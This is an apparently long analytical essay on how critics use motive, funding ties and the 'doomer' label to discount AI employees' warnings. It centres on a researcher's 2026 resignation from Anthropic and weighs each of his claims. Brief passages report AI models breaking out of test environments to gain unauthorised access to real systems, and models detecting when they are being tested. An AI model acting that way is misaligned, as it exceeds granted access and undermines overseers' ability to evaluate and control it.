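Experiments in other fields suggest that a whistleblower's motive sometimes affects how people see them. In *Stakeholders' Attributions of Whistleblowers* (2022), fraternity and sorority members found altruistic whistleblowers more likeable and credible than selfish ones, but the paper's summary reports no such effect among university alumni. Both groups found whistleblowers more credible if they had taken no part in the wrongdoing. This could count against AI employees, who helped build the systems they warn about, even though people who took part often know the most.

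People may suspect a whistleblower's motives before any critic mentions them. When they read about a doctor who reports a colleague's false billing, they think better of him if he goes to the hospital's compliance department or the authorities than if he goes to a newspaper. A possible reason, according to *Virtue Discounting*, is that people see less virtue in a good deed done in public because they infer that the person wanted a better reputation. When the researchers told participants the motive, it no longer mattered whether the deed was public. *The tainted altruism effect* repeated an earlier experiment and confirmed that people value a good deed less if its motive was even partly selfish.

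An employee who warns the public therefore probably starts at a disadvantage. Evidence about motive, such as Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, might reduce that disadvantage. But these experiments on good deeds measured what people thought of a person, not whether they believed what that person reported.

### Tests of messages about AI

The closest evidence on AI warnings comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script in favour of AI safety rules. The July script used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced those warnings with an account of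 the Hugging Face break-in. Participants then found catastrophe much more plausible, and many were horrified.

This suggests that a documented event can persuade people who distrust the person giving a warning. But Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it changed other things between the rounds, such as adding an admission to the August script that the danger sounded like science fiction. An engineer who had resigned might also have been more convincing than Musk, Altman and Amodei, who are rich executives selling AI.

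A larger study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The study compared topics rather than speakers, so it can't show how much a speaker's reputation matters. It does suggest that when an employee combines a forecast of extinction with a complaint about a missed safety check, the forecast may be the less persuasive of the two.

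### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk. She calculates that a small group of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

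Weiss-Blatt's work is good evidence that a few donors have strongly influenced the field. But the $1 billion includes money for research, so it is not the cost of a publicity campaign. The poll is also weak evidence, because China and the United States differ in many ways that could affect how people feel about AI.

A survey by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people worry about "cheating, bias, job loss" instead. If the donors had caused Americans' distrust of AI, Americans would probably share the donors' fears. Sacks could answer that years of alarming publicity made people more receptive to bad news about AI in general, but he would need evidence that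 people who saw the publicity came to distrust AI more than similar people who did not.

Sacks also had a financial interest. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of him, says he had hundreds of investments in cryptocurrency and AI companies that conflicted with his government work. That is a reason to check his claims about public opinion, but it doesn't affect Weiss-Blatt's figures, which anyone can compare with the donors' published grants.

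### Political groups and paid influencers

The AI industry also paid for political campaigns. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. The largest in AI, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). In a press release quoted by Fortune (2025), the group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and politicians who support them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that industry-backed super PACs accuse "doomers" of impeding American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic.

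These groups' budgets are a poor measure of how much they spent on spreading the label. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the midterm elections. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". A voter could watch either without hearing about effective altruism or learning that AI companies' money was involved.

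Other groups disclose less about their money. Innovation Council Action, which Sacks endorsed, said it had $100 million to promote Trump's AI policies. It doesn't have to name its donors, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. But Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found that the group had started weakly, with a defunct political committee and a YouTube video few people watched.

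In November 2026 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that over 80 influencers had "likely" received money for sharing mostly pro-industry articles on X, some of which attacked "AI doomers". The Midas Project, a campaign group that criticises AI companies, publishes Model Republic. Model Republic's reporter followed the links in the posts and found that they passed through a tracking address connected to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for clicks. He identified at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Most of the posts were not labelled as advertisements.

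The tracking links are strong evidence that Urban Legend organised the posts, but the article has less evidence about who paid for them. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group with ties to Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The link to Innovation Council Action is weaker because it rests partly on influencers promoting articles by one of the group's advisers. The influencers also attacked doomers less often than they called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke" or defended the administration's policy on selling chips to China. Model Republic therefore shows that people were probably paying to spread hostility to doomers, but not that they were responsible for most of it.

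### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Trump administration went further than the influencers, using the label while it punished a company. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow any lawful use. His memo's section on responsible AI was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

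This was an insider warning, because a chief executive said his own product would be dangerous if the military used it in certain ways. The next day Hegseth posted a reply, which the EA Forum thread *Department of War* reproduces in full. He accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", mocked its "defective altruism" and announced that he was designating it a supply-chain risk, which would bar military contractors from doing business with it. Another senior Pentagon official called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

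Hegseth did answer part of Amodei's statement. He argued that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the armed forces operate. This is a serious position on who should set the limits, but neither it nor a remark about effective altruism addresses whether Claude is reliable enough to control weapons. At a meeting three days earlier, Hegseth had called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an account by the company's head of policy that the government did not dispute.

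In March a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures. Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes her view that the record supported an inference that the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation. It found that the government's only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was a lack of "trust", which rested on the company's criticism and its dealings with the press. But in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law. Both cases were about what a government may do to a supplier, so neither settles whether Amodei was right about autonomous weapons.

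### Money on the safety side

People who warn about AI have wealthy backers too. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that tech donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that safety groups had begun paying for videos for the public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 such projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, another nonprofit, had drawn about 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel, but 1.6 million from one paid collaboration with a YouTuber. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society.

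The safety side also spends money on elections. The Intercept counted $50.7 million in primary-election spending by Leading the Future and its rival Public First, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Public First is a network that supports AI regulation and has received money from Anthropic. Of the $50.7 million, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York and lost his primary in June. Hashim and Irwin reported that by October, Leading the Future had gone a quarter without new donations, while safety groups had become a major source of campaign money.

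A reader who distrusts an influencer's attack on doomers because the influencer was paid should also be wary of a paid video about extinction. But none of this spending shows that a campaign group paid for or helped write any particular employee's warning.

### Whether advocates share the blame for the label

Some critics argue that safety advocates have made the label easy to use. ControlAI helped make a video called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the creators in Berkeley that his video about an Anthropic experiment had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in its title with "murder", and that it then drew 10 million views. The word came from a detail in Anthropic's paper, but most people would probably expect the new title to describe something more dramatic than a laboratory test. Viewers who later feel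 misled may be less willing to believe an employee like Ruiz, even if she has never exaggerated anything.

The criticism became more serious in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Authorities charged a 20-year-old Texas man. Police said he was carrying an anti-AI document, and an online account in his name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two days later, someone reported gunfire near the house, but police released the people they had first arrested. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, blamed doomers' rhetoric, saying irresponsible ideas "do have consequences".

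Lehane has a point about rhetoric. People who tell a mass audience that a few named executives are about to kill everyone should expect some listeners to think violence is justified, and should say clearly that it isn't. The risk that a warning might provoke violence is a reason to word it carefully, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false. Most people who warn about AI also ask for laws, tests or treaties. Lehane's description of doomers as people with "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity" doesn't fit Leike, who complained about computing power.

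Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* makes the same accusation against the executives. It notes that Altman once warned that the worst outcome could be "lights-out for all of us", and argues that such statements were partly a sales tactic. The evidence for that is thin, but the article is right that OpenAI can't blame only its critics for frightening talk. If Altman could say this without encouraging violence, a former employee could too.

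Merve Hickok leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money on both sides has polarised the field, so that policymakers see AI safety as something either to embrace or to resist. An employee who reports a missed safety check may then seem to be taking a side, whatever they intended.

### Why whistleblower law ignores motive

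The United Kingdom's 1998 whistleblowing law protected workers only if they acted "in good faith". A centre for unemployed people in Derbyshire dismissed an employee, Mrs Street, after she accused its manager of fraud. An employment tribunal accepted that she believed her allegations, but found that she had made them out of personal hostility to the manager. In 2004 the Court of Appeal agreed that she had therefore lost the law's protection.

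Parliament removed this condition in 2013. A worker must now reasonably believe that the information tends to show wrongdoing and that disclosing it is in the public interest. Motive can still affect compensation, which a tribunal can reduce by up to 25 per cent if the worker acted in bad faith.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive (2019/1937) protects people who report breaches of EU law only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. Recital 32, part of the directive's explanatory introduction, says that their motives "should be irrelevant in deciding whether they should receive protection". People keep their protection if they make an honest mistake, but not if they knowingly report false information.

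California's SB 53 and a proposed US federal law also base protection on what an employee had reason to believe, regardless of whether the employee is an effective altruist. SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation or a security vulnerability.

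The reason for ignoring motive is practical. A regulator needs to know about a skipped safety test even if the engineer who reports it hates her boss. Many whistleblowers have a grudge by the time they go to a regulator, often because their managers ignored them. If the law required pure motives, companies could defend themselves by investigating an employee's friends, donors and private messages, and other employees would learn to keep quiet.

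Some American laws reward self-interest. Bradley Birkenfeld, a former banker at UBS, went to prison for helping a client evade tax, and in 2012 the US tax authority paid him $104 million for information about how the bank had helped its American clients hide money. Despite his crime and the payment, his information was valuable because investigators could use it.

These laws govern how an employer may treat an employee, not how much anyone should believe what the employee reports. A tribunal can protect Ruiz's job if it decides she had good reason to think the safety report was late, even if the report had arrived on time. An investigator whose only evidence is her word should still ask whether she has a grudge.

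The laws also leave many insider warnings unprotected. SB 53 covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not open letters. If Ruiz had still worked at her company and had taken her evidence about the missing report to the attorney general, she might have qualified for protection, provided that the law required the company to follow the policy it broke. Her forecast of catastrophe would be much less likely to qualify, because it doesn't identify a specific danger from anything her company has done.

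## The Coxon resignation of September 2026 as a test

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a useful test of the ideology charge because critics looked into his past within days and several colleagues said publicly how much of his warning they accepted.

Coxon is British and was 27 when he resigned. He had studied mathematics at Cambridge and worked as a biostatistician before he joined OpenAI in 2023, and he moved to Anthropic in 2026. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast amount of text. ABC News, in *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), mistakenly introduced him as a former safety researcher. Because he wasn't one, critics can't explain his fears by how companies recruit for their safety teams. He would have seen in his job how quickly models were improving, but he probably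 saw less of what executives decided about safety.

### What Coxon wrote

Coxon posted his statement on X on 8 September, and *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced it in full. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. He wrote that the people building them sincerely believe that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

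Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, which he thought the Hugging Face break-in had made more likely. But he thought preventing a global race might take something more drastic, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

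Reading Coxon's post as an eyewitness report of misconduct at Anthropic overstates what he claimed. He did not accuse anyone of breaking a law or a company policy, name an executive, publish a document or put a number on the chance of extinction. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon told Axios the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Coxon was worried about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

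The post reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), although other outlets reported that figure as views, which can include several by the same person. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Lichtenberg reported that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Coxon told ABC News that he "wasn't actually hoping for any big response". He had given the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, so he must have hoped for some response.

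### The colleagues who agreed

By the next morning Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 per cent. Alignment is the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger thought that Anthropic was doing what it could, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quoted these words accurately but summarised them as an admission that Anthropic was not on a path to finding a plan. Hubinger's wording is weaker, because a company that is not clearly on track might still be on track.

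Two other Anthropic researchers supported Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction", as Fortune reported. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

These colleagues confirmed less of the post than the headlines suggested. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people who build AI think it could kill everyone. But Hubinger referred to a ten-year period, which ends in 2036, while Coxon had written about the end of the decade. Hubinger also thinks Anthropic is trying its best, which fits poorly with Coxon's accusation that it is acting irresponsibly, though a company could do its best at something it should not attempt. It is unclear from Benton's phrase which parts of the account he thought were accurate.

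On 12 September, Dario Amodei published a letter, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow down. Coxon told ABC News that this was "a substantial step towards what I was talking about". Amodei had endorsed something close to Coxon's remedy, but that doesn't mean he agreed that his own company was gambling with people's lives. He had also signed the July staff letter on pacing AI, so he already supported the idea before Coxon resigned.

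### The case against Coxon

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build AGI and helped to popularise the term, made the charge most fully. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) objected to the popular story that a programmer had become alarmed by what he saw at work. In 2021, before working at an AI company, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two EA funds. In 2022 he received $20,159 from a "long-term future scholarship" run by Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Goertzel took that figure from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits.

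Goertzel concluded that Coxon was an effective altruist first and an AI researcher second, and had followed 80,000 Hours' advice to take a job at a leading company and change it from within. Whatever Coxon saw there, Goertzel wrote, "he was already looking at it through the EA/doomer lens". Coxon had also told *Time* that he admired Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, and hoped to do similar work. Goertzel took this to mean that Coxon's next job would be advocacy.

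Parker Thayer, a researcher who studied how the post spread, thought it was "the start of a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Ough (2026) described Thayer's evidence in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*. Accounts belonging to "AI doomers" had shared the post in its first minutes, which strongly affect how widely X shows a post. Thayer traced these people to overlapping networks of donors, including Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and pointed out that Moskovitz and Tallinn, who provide much of the money, were also Anthropic investors. He also found it suspicious that Coxon had come forward just before the release of radical AI legislation.

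Elon Musk replied to Thayer that the groundwork for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had taken a long time to prepare, and that Coxon's post was only the match that lit the fire. David Sacks had accused Open Philanthropy of spreading fear of AI with "propaganda money" ten months earlier (Fortune, 2025), before Coxon joined Anthropic, so his accusation is not evidence about Coxon.

On 24 September the media company Pirate Wires published a more damaging allegation in a post, which SmokingJoe (2026), a user of the forum Free Republic, copied in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. According to Pirate Wires, Coxon had insisted he wasn't working with any outside organisation, but sources familiar with the matter said DEY., a public relations firm with many clients in AI safety, was booking his interviews. One source with direct knowledge said DEY. had also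 booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

If all of this is true, Coxon took jobs at two AI companies when he already feared AI, left when the public was ready to listen, and had professional help that he denied having. His alarm would then be poor evidence of anything he saw at work, and the publicity would be poor evidence of how many people had reached the same view by themselves.

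### How well the evidence holds up

The scholarship programme certainly existed, but Goertzel calls the exact size of Coxon's scholarship "online gossip", because the records of who received what no longer seem to be public. Even if the figure is right, a payment of that size in 2022 gave Coxon no financial reason to resign in 2026. The scholarship is better evidence of his interests, since a student who applies for money to work on the long-term future has probably read something about AI risk. The fellowship is weaker evidence, because studying at a college that has taken money from EA funds doesn't make someone an effective altruist. The college's focus on politics only makes it likely that Coxon was interested in politics.

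So Goertzel is probably right that Coxon was worried before he was hired, although something Coxon wrote at the time would be much better evidence than a grant. This corrects the press's account more than Coxon's own, since he told readers how long he had worked on AI and never claimed that the work had made him worried. But he didn't mention his earlier interest in the subject, and many readers probably assumed that his fear began on the job.

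An early belief can't by itself explain why Coxon resigned when he did. Even if he feared AI in 2022, he spent the next three years making models more capable. Goertzel thinks Coxon was waiting until his resignation would have the most effect. Coxon told Mills he left because models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win was growing. Both explanations fit the date, since the Hugging Face break-in had made the risk seem more real to people inside the companies and to the public.

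Coxon's finances fit his own explanation better than Goertzel's. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which he accused in the same post. Someone planning a publicity campaign long in advance could have waited two more months and left much richer, though giving up the shares made Coxon a more persuasive spokesman. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but it is weaker than the evidence for Kokotajlo, who risked shares he had already earned.

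What Thayer observed in the first few minutes is to be expected even without a plot, because people who already worry about extinction follow each other and are the first to share a post like Coxon's. Messages sent before the post asking people to be ready would show coordination, but common donors don't. The motive Thayer gives the donors is also puzzling, since Moskovitz and Tallinn would lose their investments in Anthropic if the government regulated AI "into oblivion", as he put it. Ough describes a more plausible version, in which the leading companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. But Coxon suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would hurt those companies most.

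The Pirate Wires report matters more than the scholarship or the donors because it concerns Coxon's honesty. Its sources are anonymous and contradict what Coxon had said, so the matter remains in dispute. A contract or an email could settle it, and the dates would matter. Someone who suddenly gets hundreds of interview requests may well accept a publicist's help, and if Coxon did so only after denying he had any, the denial was true when he made it. If DEY. did arrange Soares's interviews around the announcement, somebody at the firm knew about the announcement beforehand. Coxon may not have been the one who told them, but his denial would still need a good explanation.

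Planning a warning doesn't make it false. Most whistleblowers who go to the press choose when to speak, and Coxon's deal with the *Wall Street Journal* already shows that he did not post on impulse.

### The claims one by one

**People who build AI fear that it could kill everyone.** Readers don't need to take Coxon's word for this. Hubinger and Marks can report their own beliefs, and when journalists asked Coxon about the label "doomer", he told them to look at what the chief executives had said in public. Ties to the AI safety community give no reason to discount the claim, because it is about what these people believe, and a critic who replies that Anthropic is full of doomers is agreeing with it.

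The ties do matter when judging how common the belief is. Three researchers who chose to reply, all of whom work on safety, can't represent the whole company. Coxon's remark that many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes suggests that "the people building AI" was too broad. But he also told ABC News that a conversation about the big risks came up around twice a week "no matter where you are in the company". Employees in other departments could easily confirm or deny that, whether or not they share his fears.

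The claim that executives are more frightened in private than they admit rests almost entirely on Coxon's word. Other people were presumably present at these conversations, but he didn't say who, and Benton's general endorsement doesn't show that Benton heard the same things. Coxon's outlook could also have affected what he heard, because someone who expects a catastrophe may mistake ordinary doubt for fear. The claim is also a little hard to reconcile with his argument that the chief executives have already said in public that AI might cause extinction.

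The allegation about the publicist bears most directly on this claim. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that executives hide their fear, and thinks Coxon four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. His report should make the reader 80 per cent confident. If he turned out to have lied about DEY., the reader might reasonably cut the ratio from four to two, lowering that confidence to 67 per cent. The scholarship justifies a smaller cut, since it suggests that he might have misheard people but not that he would invent what they said.

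**The companies are racing.** Outsiders could see that Anthropic and OpenAI were competing fiercely and that both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped staff justify pushing ahead. This is a first-hand observation about Anthropic, and not an obvious one for a doomer to invent, because it suggests that the fear of competitors is partly exaggerated. Any of his former colleagues could say whether they had noticed it too.

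**Neither company is acting responsibly.** This claim is a judgment that depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten will call a race reckless even if every company follows its own safety rules, while someone who puts it at one in a million may see ordinary competition. Coxon's outlook therefore matters more here than anywhere else in the post except the forecasts, and a reader who doesn't share it has good reason to ask for examples. He had none from Anthropic and gave none from OpenAI, where he had spent much longer.

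The accusation doesn't depend only on Coxon. Both companies disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and both paused some of their testing while adding safeguards. Readers can judge these incidents without trusting Coxon or knowing who paid for his studies, though a critic can argue that the companies handled them well.

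**AI will soon be superhuman.** Coxon wrote that these systems would be able to "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight". Both phrases are exaggerations if taken literally. But his forecast of rapid progress deserves more weight than his views on how companies treat safety, because pretraining researchers see early how much better each new model is. Engineers who think AI is harmless could have made the same forecast.

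In interviews Coxon added that models can now detect when they are being tested, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Other specialists can check this by running their own tests. Once they have, his ties are almost no reason to discount the claim.

Hubinger, not Coxon, said that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence, and his statement is the most valuable evidence to come out of the affair. He leads the research that would produce such a plan, so he didn't have to learn from Coxon or an essay that there wasn't one. He was also speaking against his employer's interest. Anthropic presents itself as the responsible AI company, and investors considering buying its shares would probably prefer to hear that it knows how to control what it is building.

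A critic could answer that the admission hurt Hubinger less than it seems to. The head of a research team has a reason to say that its problem is unsolved, because unsolved problems attract money and staff, and Anthropic's reputation depends partly on seeming worried. This argument has some merit, but anyone at Anthropic who thought Hubinger was wrong could point to the plan. His outlook might also lead him to set a high standard for what counts as a plan. A researcher who expects superintelligence to behave much like today's models might think that more testing and monitoring is a good plan.

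Those are reasons to give the admission slightly less weight. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI made a similar one the same month. He and Hubinger share an outlook, but they know the research of different companies, so they corroborate each other on this point.

**The chance of extinction is above 10 per cent.** This number also came from Hubinger, but his job gives it much less authority. Someone can know that a problem is unsolved without knowing that failing to solve it will kill everyone within ten years. Hubinger worked at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute before he joined Anthropic, and a reader who knew this could have predicted a high estimate. It is one more forecast from people who have read the same arguments and discussed them with each other.

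That doesn't make Hubinger's estimate absurd, since many researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a chance at least as high. But they were considering a much longer period than his ten years, so his estimate is much more alarming. Readers who already knew the typical views of worried AI researchers should hardly change their minds because of it. They should give more weight to his reasons, if he sets them out.

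Coxon recommended that companies slow down, perhaps under a temporary ban. Readers can assess this recommendation without trusting him, because his past doesn't affect whether China would comply, how anyone would check, or how much the delay would harm people who might benefit from new medicines.

### Four public replies

The four tests for substitution are whether a reply names the claim it disputes, addresses what people can check, specifies how large the discount should be, and treats both sides alike.

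Musk's remark about a "psy op" fails all four tests. He didn't say which of Coxon's claims was false, and who prepared the ground for the post is not evidence about AI. If he meant that readers should ignore the warning completely, he gave no reason for going that far. He also owns a competitor of both companies, and he has often warned about the dangers of AI himself, so by his own standard his warnings would have helped prepare the ground too.

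The best critical reply hardly discussed Coxon's connections. In *an ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, the reporter Forlini (2026) complained that the post was vague and had "no proof". Coxon had written that the companies were moving too fast, but he shared no emails, screenshots or examples of executives disregarding a warning sign. Forlini asked for evidence for a specific claim and didn't ask readers to discount Coxon because of his ties, so the last two tests hardly apply. A confidentiality agreement may have prevented him from publishing documents, but readers still had no evidence to examine.

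Forlini was less fair in complaining that Coxon failed to say what anyone should do. Coxon had suggested agreements between companies and raised the possibility of a temporary ban, though he didn't explain how either would work.

Goertzel's essay is harder to classify. He clearly identified the story he was disputing, acknowledged that the figure for the scholarship was uncertain, and accepted that Coxon was a skilled engineer whose fears seemed "heartfelt". He wrote that he would probably have hired Coxon if Coxon weren't a doomer. The essay passes the first two tests as a correction to the idea that an innocent programmer had stumbled on a terrible secret, but not as a reason to dismiss the warning, because nothing in Coxon's biography bears on whether Anthropic has a plan for superintelligence. Goertzel also didn't say how much less readers should believe someone who was worried before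 he was hired.

Supporters can use substitution too. An article in the newsletter Obsolete attributed the doubts about Coxon to "conspiracy theories from the usual suspects" and argued that no fake grassroots campaign could get more than 100 million views in a day. The quoted phrase labels the doubters without identifying which allegation is wrong, though anyone could have checked Thayer's claim about the accounts that first shared the post. The argument about views is also weak, because a publicist might start something that millions of real people then share.

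The rest of the article does not treat the two sides evenly. It carefully traces the money and personal connections between OpenAI's executives and Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, and treats them as evidence of who is behind the group's attacks. Thayer had used the same method on Coxon's supporters. The article also relies on the work of Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who had exposed an industry-funded group's payments to influencers. Lorenz herself had accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without giving specific instances of negligence. She was not a predictable critic of Coxon, and her complaint needed an answer.
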